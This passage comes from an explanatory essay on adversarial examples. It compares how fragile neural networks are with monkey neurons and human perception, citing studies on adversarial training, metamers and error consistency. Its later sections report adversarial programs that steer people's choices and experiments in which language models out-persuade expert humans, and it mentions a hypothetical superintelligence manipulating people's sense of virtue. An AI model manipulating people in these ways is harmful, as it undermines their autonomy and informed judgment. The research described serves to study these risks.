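In the essay on squiggles, Davis takes the result of Gaziv and colleagues as a hopeful sign. It suggests that whatever is alien in a standard network's categories comes from how engineers train it, and that better training can remove it. The experiment supports this more directly than most. The standard and robust networks had the same design, so adversarial training is presumably why the robust networks' changes affected people much more.

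Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, expressed doubts in the comments on Davis's essay. Some doubt is warranted, partly because more adversarial training didn't bring the networks steadily closer to people. The network trained with a budget of 10 matched human answers no better than the one trained with a budget of 3, and its changes disrupted people less than changes of the same size from the other network.

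Adversarial training also teaches a network only to keep its answer when the picture changes slightly, not to drop it when the object disappears. A person who went on seeing a frog in coloured noise would seem at least as strange as one who saw a gibbon in a panda. Borji tried the reverse attack on a network that adversarial training had made fairly robust, with 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks. It kept its original label every time, as the undefended network did.

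The computing power required is another difficulty. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how accuracy under attack grows with the size of the network and the amount of training. They predict that, with existing methods, accuracy will level off at around 90% on CIFAR-10, about the same as their estimate for people on the same attacked pictures. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. They conclude that progress will need more efficient training methods and better network designs, not just more computing power.

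Even a network that matched people's score might not share their categories, as Reznik and colleagues found with today's strong robust networks. Davis could reply that these networks are only partly trained by the standard that matters, since attacks still change many of their answers. The result of Gaziv and colleagues partly supports that reply, because it shows that adversarial training moves a network's weak points closer to people's. It doesn't show whether more training of the same kind would move the rest.

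## Are neurons in the visual brain as easily disturbed as units in a network?

In the experiments on people, researchers computed changes on networks and hoped they would carry over to human vision. Electrodes in a monkey's visual cortex allow a more direct attack. Researchers can train a network to predict how particular neurons will respond to a picture, use the network to compute changes to the picture, show the monkey the changed picture, and use the neurons' real responses to improve the predictions. This is still a transfer attack, because the gradients come from the network, but it is closer to a white-box attack than anything researchers can do with human volunteers.

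### Attacks on single recording sites

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked 21 recording sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, or IT. This is the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects, and each site picks up the activity of several neighbouring neurons. They started with a robust network and gave it 21 outputs, one for each site. On each of six days they went through the same steps:

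1. For each site, they computed small changes to new photographs that the model expected to raise or lower the site's activity as much as possible.
2. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each, in random order, and counted the electrical spikes at each site.
3. They retrained the model on these responses.

Because of the refitting, changes with an L2 length of 1 moved the sites' activity 2.7 times as far on the last day as on the second.

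To compare sites with network units, Guo and colleagues used normalised sensitivity. Write r(x) for a site's response to picture x, and σ for the standard deviation of its responses to many ordinary pictures. Then

s(ε) = (1/σ) · average over x of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + d)| ].

If a site's responses have a standard deviation of 20 spikes per second, and the worst change shifts them by 30 on average, its normalised sensitivity is 1.5.

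By this measure, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network's last layer before the labels, but slightly more sensitive than the same kind of units in two robust networks. The figure for the sites is a lower bound on their sensitivity, because the attacks on them relied on an imperfect model of the monkey's neurons, whereas the attacks on the network units were white-box. The main weakness is that all the neural data come from one monkey.

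The attacks could also reverse what a site seemed to prefer. One site responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, until a change of length 2.5 made it respond to a dog as strongly as to a gauge. Across 17 sites, the change needed averaged about 4. With changes of length up to 10, pictures from non-preferred categories drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from their preferred categories. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category.

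Reversing a site's preference took a change of length about 4 on average, which is close to the largest that the crocodile conjecture allows. It is less than half the length at which people began to name the attacker's chosen animal in the 2023 experiment with robust networks. Guo and colleagues also asked 50 people whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical. When the pictures differed by a change of length 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

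### From single sites to groups of neurons

A site's preference for gauges is very different from a decision about what is in a picture. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) came closer to such a decision by attacking a category. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and trained a simple classifier to tell from the neurons' joint activity whether the monkey was looking at a human face or a monkey face. The classifier was about 98% accurate on unaltered faces.

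They then altered pictures in several ways. One method used a network fitted to 22 of the neurons. Others blended in a real face from the target category, or used a network that had learned to turn human faces into monkey faces. People sorted the same pictures, with at least a second to look at each. The table gives the best result for each kind of change at the largest size tested, which changed a typical pixel by about 28 steps out of 255.

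| Attempted change | Neurons' category switched | People's answer switched | People's answer switched by the best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 21% | 64% | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% | 77% | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% | 94% | 18% |

The controls were untargeted damage, such as blurring, and targeted alterations turned upside down.

The first row is the most interesting because the method fitted to monkey neurons worked best on people. It did better than blending in a monkey face, so the model had apparently captured something about faces that people and monkeys share. In the other two rows, blending worked best on people, which is unsurprising because it faintly adds a face to the image.

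The results for neurons are less convincing. Blurring and similar damage also switched many monkey faces to "human", so the 69% is weak evidence. Even the 21% is only five points above the 16% that the same method reached in its upside-down control.

Changes computed on 14 standard networks had almost no effect on the neurons or on people, even when the changes were easy to see. Yuan and colleagues estimate that switching the category of half the faces took changes over 100 times larger for people than for networks. But their measure squares the change to each pixel, which inflates the ratio. For human faces switched to monkey faces, the typical change was about 27 steps for people and 1.4 for networks, a ratio of about 19. The gap is still large, and some of it presumably comes from the attackers' better access to networks.

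*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) later showed that an attacker can steer several sites at once. The team recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in three monkeys. On the first day they fitted a robust network to the sites, and on the second they tested image changes meant to push the sites' joint activity in a chosen direction without otherwise altering it. Some changes were meant to raise activity at one site and keep the rest steady, and others to raise several sites together.

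The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, and a site's normal range spans about four. Unintended shifts were about 2.6 times smaller. Because they varied from picture to picture, averaging over several pictures partly cancelled them out and raised the ratio to 4.9. The model had predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. It also predicted that no single pattern would work on every picture, so each photograph needed its own change. Most of the changes were nearly invisible to the researchers, but they didn't test this on viewers.

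### Do the same changes disturb networks and neurons?

Two systems can be equally fragile and still have different weaknesses. To test for this, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, fitted a standard and a robust network of the same design to face-selective sites in two monkeys. Both networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to make series of pictures predicted to gradually raise or lower a site's activity.

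The correlation between intended and actual activity was 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second with the robust network, compared with 0.470 and 0.308 with the standard network. The robust network seemed to alter the contours of faces, while the standard one relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how a model can predict neurons well but control them badly. The model predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of picture features, w · x, whereas the most efficient change to a picture follows the weights w. Fine detail varies little between natural photographs, so a wrong weight on it hardly affects the predictions, but it does misdirect the change to the picture.

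Suppose a neuron responds only to a face's outline, with a weight of 1, and a model of the neuron gives the outline the same weight but also gives fine texture a weight of 5. If texture varies a hundred times less than outline in photographs, the model will predict the neuron's responses almost perfectly. But if an image is changed in the direction of the model's weights, 25/26 of the change's squared length is in texture, which the neuron ignores. The neuron's response therefore changes only 1/√26, or about a fifth, as much as it would for a change of the same size to the outline alone.

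This helps explain why a standard network's adversarial examples have so little effect on people. Many of them may rely on directions in which the network has large weights and the brain has almost none. That counts in favour of the divergence inference, at least for standard networks. Robust networks resemble the brain more closely, although Reznik and colleagues caution that a partial match could produce the same transfer without shared category boundaries.

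Human brain imaging supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to existing scans of four people, using brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and then attacked these models. Image changes with an L2 length of 5 drastically shifted the predictions of models built on standard networks, and a change that worked on one such model rarely worked on another. Models built on robust networks were more stable. Shifting their predictions took larger changes, which also made sense to a viewer. For instance, changes that raised the predicted response of the face region made a picture more face-like.

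They didn't scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, so these are predictions about brains. They also assume that a good model of the brain shouldn't react to changes people can't see, and the monkey recordings give some reason to doubt that. But a scan averages over far more neurons than an electrode does, so both results could be right.

### If single sites are fragile, why is recognition stable?

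Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and suggest two explanations. Recognition may be less robust than it seems, or some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across many IT neurons or at a later stage. The first explanation is partly true, since people do misname animals after large enough changes. But much smaller changes reverse the preferences of single sites, so some correction still seems necessary.

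The simplest possible explanation is that the brain averages over many neurons. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue that there is a paradox only if a few IT neurons represent each category. If the monkey still saw a dog, as they assume it did, activity at one gauge-preferring site wasn't enough to make it see a gauge. They add that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not, and vice versa.

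This seems right, but averaging doesn't protect against every attack. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 1,000 sites. Moving one site by 1.5 standard deviations moves the average by only 0.0015. But if an attacker moves every site by 0.1 in the same direction, the average also moves by 0.1, while independent random variation would typically move it by about 0.03. Many small effects add up here just as they do in an artificial network, so the brain must also make it hard to push many neurons the same way at once.

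Some evidence suggests that the visual brain as a whole is harder to disturb than its single neurons. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that training networks to match activity in human visual areas made them harder to attack, and that matching later areas helped more than matching the first one. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that a classifier reading many neurons together kept the right category for most human faces, despite changes about ten times as large as those that reversed single sites' preferences. Their model of the neurons was much cruder in this test, though, so a better attack might have succeeded more often.

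Noise may also protect neurons from small attacks, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time it receives the same input and a small enough change may get lost in that variation. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) added neuron-like randomness to artificial networks for vision and hearing. The networks became more robust, and their responses to ordinary and slightly altered inputs overlapped. The overlap disappeared with stronger attacks, and too much noise made the networks worse at ordinary recognition. Noise is therefore unlikely to hide changes that push a site's response well above its response to the pictures that usually excite it most. Averaging the responses would also remove much of the noise and some of the protection it gives.

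Feedback could correct a misleading first response. Guo and colleagues counted spikes only from 70 to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, so they would have missed a later correction. In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* (2021), Zhang, Duan and colleagues scanned three people as they viewed each picture for two seconds. Pictures altered to fool the network AlexNet produced activity patterns much like those for the originals, and the researchers suggest feedback as one reason. But the changes targeted AlexNet, not the viewers' brains, so they may never have disturbed the neurons.

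Finally, much of what happens in IT may not affect later stages. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may go with nearly the same percept, which would explain how a change can strongly affect ten sites yet be almost invisible to a viewer. But some activity in IT does affect later stages. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), electrical stimulation of IT shifted monkeys' choices about what they saw, although fading signals from the electrodes limited the tests. *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?* stimulates IT neurons with light, which monkeys notice least when looking at a blank screen. Either activity within IT damps the disturbance, or the disturbance survives but is too weak for later stages to detect.

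The evidence doesn't yet single out one of these answers, and several could be true together. In the experiments of Guo, Yuan and Gaziv, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot. A better test would use changes aimed at a monkey's decision, refine them over several days, and record its neurons and its choices at the same time.

The recordings partly support the human-error reply. They show that a brain with ordinary vision can contain neurons as fragile as the units of a robust network, so fragile units alone don't make a network's concepts alien. But the divergence inference starts from the network's final answer, and no one has shown that a monkey's final answer is equally fragile.

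### Is "good" as fragile as "dog"?

Some people have drawn much broader conclusions from the monkey experiment. In a 2022 forum discussion, *[Link] Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, one comment extends it to moral concepts. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A monkey's visual concepts are about as robust as those of an adversarially trained network.
2. Human visual concepts are much like a monkey's.
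3. The human cortex has more or less the same structure everywhere, including the areas for language and abstract planning.
4. So a person's concept of "good" is about as robust as their concept of "dog".
5. So a machine could develop a concept of "good" at least as robust as a person's.

The discussion also raises a more worrying possibility, that a superintelligent system might arrange someone's surroundings to excite their "virtue detector" areas as much as possible. The result would feel extremely virtuous to that person, but perhaps to nobody else.

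The first premise goes beyond the evidence, because Guo and colleagues measured responses at recording sites, not concepts. They found each site's preferred category by comparing its responses to 1,000 kinds of picture. A site can respond most to pressure gauges even if the monkey doesn't know what a pressure gauge is. If recognition depends on many neurons and later stages of processing, the concept could be much more robust than any one site.

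Even if every area of the cortex had exactly the same structure, the areas needn't be equally robust. Guo and colleagues compared a standard and a robust version of the same network design, and the standard version's units were more than ten times as sensitive because of how it was trained. People learn what "dog" means largely from seeing dogs, and what "good" means from years of stories, arguments and other people's reactions, so there is little reason to expect the two concepts to be equally fragile.

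It is also unclear what "equally fragile" would mean for moral judgements. With pictures, researchers can compare systems by limiting the attacker to changes of the same size. There is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to a description of someone's behaviour, and changing one word can rightly reverse a moral judgement. For example, someone who judges "She told him the truth" differently from "She told him the lie" hasn't been fooled, even though the sentences differ by only one word.

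Even if the argument worked up to step 4, the machine's concept might be as stable as ours and still apply to different things, as the categories of robust image networks sometimes do. The monkey experiment is a reason not to assume that moral concepts are immune to this kind of attack, but it can't show how vulnerable they are.

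## Do people and networks fail on the same inputs?

An attack on one network often works on others but usually has little effect on people, so networks seem to share a weakness that people don't have. To judge this objection to the human-error reply, we need to know how often two networks make the same errors, how often two people do, and how often a network and a person do.

To test whether people and networks fail on the same inputs, most researchers use pictures that are hard for both, such as blurred or noisy photographs, and check whether both get the same ones wrong. Adversarial attacks can't settle the question, because nobody can compute one against a person.

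### Counting shared errors

Two observers who are usually right will agree about most pictures even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share their accuracies alone would produce. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they should agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, then k = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Out of 100 pictures, each gets 20 wrong, and they share 12 of those errors instead of the expected 4.

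Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when the two observers are equally accurate, k is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce their agreement. In the example, the copied half always agrees and the other half agrees 68% of the time, so the observers agree on 84% of answers overall.

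The measure is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of pictures, and we would expect 59% by chance. Their k can't exceed about 0.15, even if the worse observer gets wrong every picture that the better one does. A low score between a person and a network may therefore partly mean that one of them is better at the task.

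### Why networks err together

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people and networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a laboratory, where they saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same pictures to 52 networks.

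Most networks, whatever their design, misclassified much the same sketches. One explanation is that they learned a common concept that people don't have. Another is that their training photographs contain patterns that really do predict the labels, and that any flexible enough learner will find them. Geirhos and colleagues suggest the second explanation and point out that it would fit with how well attacks transfer between networks. It also fits the earlier evidence for non-robust features.

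If they are right, shared errors should depend more on the training pictures than on the network's design. To test this, they compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with two others. The first, VGG-16, has a very different design but learned from the same photographs. The second was another ResNet-50, trained on photographs redone in the styles of various paintings, which replaces the original textures. The table gives the error consistency in each case.

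| Test pictures | Different design, same training pictures | Same design, different training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Photographs in painted styles | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| One object's shape with another's texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

The training pictures mattered more in every set, though only slightly more for silhouettes. This favours the second explanation, but the two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Ben, the imaginary student, learned "mammal" from a faint grain on the picture cards. Equally sharp-eyed classmates with the same cards would have learned it the same way and rejected the same cows, while students with cards from another printer would not. The classmates' agreement would show that the grain was really there, but it wouldn't make the grain part of what "mammal" means.

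The table counts against the idea that neural networks must share one alien concept simply because they are neural networks. Changing the training pictures was enough to remove much of the agreement.

### How far people err together

Human errors also carry over from one person to another, but unevenly, as "Yanny or Laurel" and the experiment with misleading lip movements showed.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, studied this more systematically, using the human answers from the 2021 study. They graded each kind of damage to a picture by how far it lowered people's accuracy, so they could compare blur with noise, for example, at the same difficulty. When the damage was mild, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues call this a "false lead", in which the damage hides the true object and makes the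 picture resemble something else in particular.

With heavier damage, errors depended more on the person, and false leads became less common. Very faint pictures were a partial exception, because people agreed closely on which ones they could recognise but seldom gave the same wrong answer. Only four people saw most kinds of damage, so these results are better evidence of the general pattern than of how much individuals vary.

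### How far people and networks err together

Early comparisons found very little overlap between the errors of people and networks. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reports that networks were remarkably consistent with one another in which inputs they got wrong, but their agreement with people was barely above chance. This was also true of CORnet-S, which some researchers had called the best current model of the primate visual pathway.

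A year later, the best of the 52 networks was a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pictures with text. Its average error consistency with people was 0.281. Klein and colleagues put the gap between people and networks at roughly 0.2, which suggests that people score between 0.4 and 0.5 with one another. The best network had therefore reached a little over half the human figure.

More accurate networks didn't reliably make more human-like errors. A network called Noisy Student correctly identified 82.9% of the altered pictures, the best result, but its error consistency with people was only 0.169. Adversarial training helped somewhat, raising error consistency from 0.178 to 0.240 for networks of one design. But it also made them worse at coping with ordinary damage to pictures, and turning a picture by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy.

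The figures since then are mixed. *LAION-C* (2025), a harder set of distorted pictures for networks trained on huge web collections, gives scores between networks and people of 0.15 to 0.45. The top of that range is about what people seemed to score with each other in the 2021 data, but the pictures are different, and each has only one human answer, so people can't be scored against each other on this set. Xu and colleagues tested 31 networks and found that none came close overall to the agreement between people. Networks trained on pictures and text together did best across easy and hard conditions. With mild damage, several networks came close to people in how often they gave the same wrong label as a person when both got a picture wrong. Some of the false leads that mislead people evidently mislead networks too. The networks in this test were image models such as CLIP and BLIP, so the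 results may not hold for the large general-purpose models of late 2026.

It is less clear how much of the remaining gap comes from different ways of seeing. Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 scores with margins of error and found that the gap between people and networks was too large to be due to chance, although many of the differences between networks could be. But people are closer to one another in accuracy than they are to most networks, which raises their scores with each other. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that unequal accuracy explains at least part of the low human–network scores. In its comparison with recordings from monkeys' brains, error consistency was 0.13 between networks and monkeys, 0.23 between networks, and 0.22 between monkeys. On that evidence, networks are about as alike as monkeys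 are, though the two groups still differ from each other.

### Pictures that a network can't tell apart

All these comparisons rely on pictures damaged without any particular network in mind. Another approach is to look for different inputs that produce the same response in a network. Vision scientists have long done this with people. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour, because they cause the same response in the eye. Such pairs are called metamers.

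Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They recorded a network's activity at one stage of processing while it handled a natural picture. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the noise produced almost the same activity at that stage. If a(x) is the activity that picture x produces, they looked for a new picture x′ with

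a(x′) ≈ a(x),

and put no limit on how different x′ could look. Because each stage gets its input from the one before, everything after the matched stage also comes out nearly the same, including the final label.

People then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They could usually recognise pictures matched at early stages, but recognition fell to near chance at the latest stages for all ten standard networks in the first experiments. Many of the pictures looked like noise, although the network labelled them as reliably as the originals. The results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and networks that recognise spoken words.

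Metamers bear more directly on whether a network's concepts are alien than small-change attacks do. In a small-change attack, the network treats two pictures differently when people see no difference, which could be only a failure of performance. A metamer shows what the network treats as alike, and we can learn a lot about someone's concept of a dog from what they count as one. If a network counts patterns of noise as dogs when no person would, its interpretation looks like one that no person could hold.

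Metamers also can't be explained by the classifier having to choose a label from its list, as fooling images can. If the noise and the dog produce the same activity inside the network, the later stages can't tell them apart, even with more labels to choose from, including "none of these". In practice the match is very close but not perfect, so a sensitive enough later stage might still find a difference.

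Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. Even so, metamers matched at late stages remained harder to recognise than natural pictures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't reliably produce more recognisable metamers. The correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance. This fits Borji's finding that a fairly robust network kept giving the same label after the object had disappeared into coloured noise.

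Metamers are weaker evidence for an alien concept that networks share. If networks shared one, a pattern that one network can't tell from a dog should look like a dog to other networks, but it usually doesn't. Feather and colleagues found that other networks' success at recognising a metamer predicted people's success well, which suggests that the strangest metamers depend on quirks of a single network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, reporting that pictures matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable, even when they are matched at the networks' late stages. Networks may therefore respond to many of the same features, which would explain why attacks transfer, but have much less in common in what they ignore.

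How a metamer looks also depends on how researchers search for it. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes another way to find pictures that a network treats as alike. For the late stages of standard networks, its method produced pictures that other networks recognised far more often than they recognised metamers. A search that starts from noise finds some of the strange pictures that a network would classify as a dog, but it doesn't show how typical they are. We also can't run the same search on a person, so we don't know what it would find.

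### Pictures made to divide networks

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, had two networks compete to predict what people would see. They looked for pictures that one network confidently gave one label and the other network confidently gave another. In its simplest form, the score for a picture x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) },

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that network A gives to label a, and likewise for B. The score is high only if A is confident that the picture shows, say, a 7 and B is confident that it shows a 3.

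When the networks disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong, and researchers can ask people which. This method therefore doesn't have to assume, as an ordinary attack does, that altering the input left the right answer unchanged.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated pictures made from nine networks that recognise handwritten digits. In the second, 60 people rated pictures made from seven networks that recognise objects. Pictures on which two standard networks disagreed were often meaningless to people, so both networks were wrong. The networks that best predicted human ratings overall were those that learn what pictures of each class tend to look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. But on the controversial object pictures alone, adversarially trained networks did about as well. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

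### When robust networks disagree

A picture that means nothing to people is a somewhat unfair test, because classifiers learn to tell objects from one another, not from meaningless patterns. Reznik and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using BigGAN, a network that generates pictures with object-like shapes. A search procedure adjusted BigGAN's inputs until two robust classifiers assigned the picture different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car".

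The researchers did this for every pairing of four strong robust networks and every combination of eight classes, and kept three pictures of each kind, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, so each picture was seen by ten people. The participants chose between the two networks' labels, with no time limit, and said how sure they were.

The four networks matched individual people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials. The majority choice among the other people who saw the same picture matched the individual's choice on 85.0% to 86.8%. The networks did no better when people said they were certain, although other people's answers then matched on about 93% of trials. So the pictures weren't simply too ambiguous for anyone to predict a person's answer.

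The result near 50% is weaker evidence of a difference between networks and people than it seems. Anyone who chooses "lion" agrees with one of the two networks and disagrees with the other, so the pair's scores on those pictures must add up to 100%. Each of the four networks is paired equally often with the other three, so the four scores must average 50%, however closely the networks' answers match people's. Two networks that each agreed with people on about 99% of all pictures would still average 50% on pictures chosen because the networks disagreed.

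One of the four networks could still have scored well above the others, though. Reznik and colleagues simulated people choosing as one network predicted, with a realistic amount of variation. That network scored about 86%, and the other three averaged about 38%. In the real data, no network came close to 86%, so none of these four had the same category boundaries as people.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures, so nothing forced their scores towards 50%. On average they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, and the best network reached 73.2%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' average was a little over half as far above chance as people's. Larger or more robust networks didn't reliably agree with people more often.

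The pictures still weren't neutral. Reznik and colleagues chose them because robust networks disagreed about them, not because people did, and the 17 were networks of that general type. Such choices can matter a great deal. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. The last small crop lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points and that of computer vision programs by only 14, which looked like a basic difference between them. But when researchers used a network's failures to choose where to crop, the network's accuracy fell more than people's. The choice of pictures could also explain some of the 14-point difference between 67.3% and 81.3%.

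The 17 networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. If they all sorted pictures by the same alien concept, they should have agreed with each other much more. They probably do share some errors, though, along with making many of their own. If each picture had one natural answer, which people and networks missed independently at fixed rates, the agreement figures involving people would require people to give that answer about 90% of the time and networks about 72%. Two networks would then agree only about 60% of the time, less than they actually did.

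The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each brain might have its own adversarial examples. This could matter because each of the four original networks agreed with people only about half the time on pictures designed around it, but 65% to 72% of the time on pictures designed around the others. Nobody has yet designed pictures around an individual person, so all the human scores come from pictures designed around something else.

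## Does the manipulation of people resemble the fooling of networks?

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used games built around individual people's habits of choice, and trained a program to steer players towards choices that the researchers had fixed in advance. This is probably the closest parallel outside perception to an adversarial attack.

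### Steering people's choices

The method has three steps:

1. Fit a small neural network to the choices of people who played a game under normal conditions, so that it predicts what they will do next.
2. Train a second program, the adversary, against that network until it reliably produces the choices the researchers want.
3. Let new people play against the adversary.

This is a transfer attack, with the fitted network as the surrogate. In two of the three games, the surrogate also tracked each new player's choices, so the adversary could adapt to that player.

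In the simplest game, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each over the game. This rule served as a perturbation budget, since otherwise the adversary could have put no rewards on the other square.

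The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. In simulations, the surrogate, which Dezfouli and colleagues had fitted to 484 earlier players, chose it 76.4% of the time.

In the simulations, the adversary rewarded the target often at the start. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square. For example, a simulated player who tried the other square and got nothing tended to go back to the target on the next turn, so the adversary could use up one of the other square's rewards on that turn.

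These tactics exploited weaknesses that were fairly specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time. Its success rate was only 58.1% against the model that stood in for people, and the adversary trained on human choices succeeded only 55.2% of the time against Q-learning.

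But the players' choices were reasonable. Suppose someone chooses the target 70 times and finds 20 rewards, and chooses the other square 30 times and finds 3. The target has produced a reward 29% of the time and the other square 10%, so anyone with that experience should prefer the target. The player has a false belief about the squares because the adversary controlled which rewards they saw.

The second game tested attention. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The rare shape appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about the individual player. It placed more of them towards the end, when players were more error-prone, but spread them out enough that players didn't become alert. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when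 the order was random. They presumably knew the rule throughout, so these were errors of performance.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could invest some with a trustee. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee then decided how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible as the trustee. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and gave nothing back in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

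They trained another trustee to make the two players' earnings equal, and tested it on 155 people. If a player invested 10 units, for instance, this trustee received 30 and gave back about 10, leaving each with 20. It narrowed the gap in earnings, so the same method can steer people towards a fair result as well as a bad one.

### Changing people's minds

Most manipulation outside the laboratory uses words, and language models now let researchers study persuasion on a very large scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that averaged nine minutes.

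In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. After one month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to provide information shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. The more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be.

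Personal targeting made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. An attack on an image network, by contrast, usually computes a new change for each picture. Still, any conversation adapts to what the other person says, and chatting was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

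*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, who competed for cash prizes. The elite debaters among them included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some later practised against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points above control |
|---|---|
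| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the length and pace of a debater's messages, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much it can say.

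Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

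Many people changed sides, even though an average shift of 14 points sounds tiny next to an attack that makes a network mislabel almost any picture. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some would probably have switched anyway, and the debaters had picked the ten positions they expected to argue best, so the result doesn't show that AI could talk people into any opinion.

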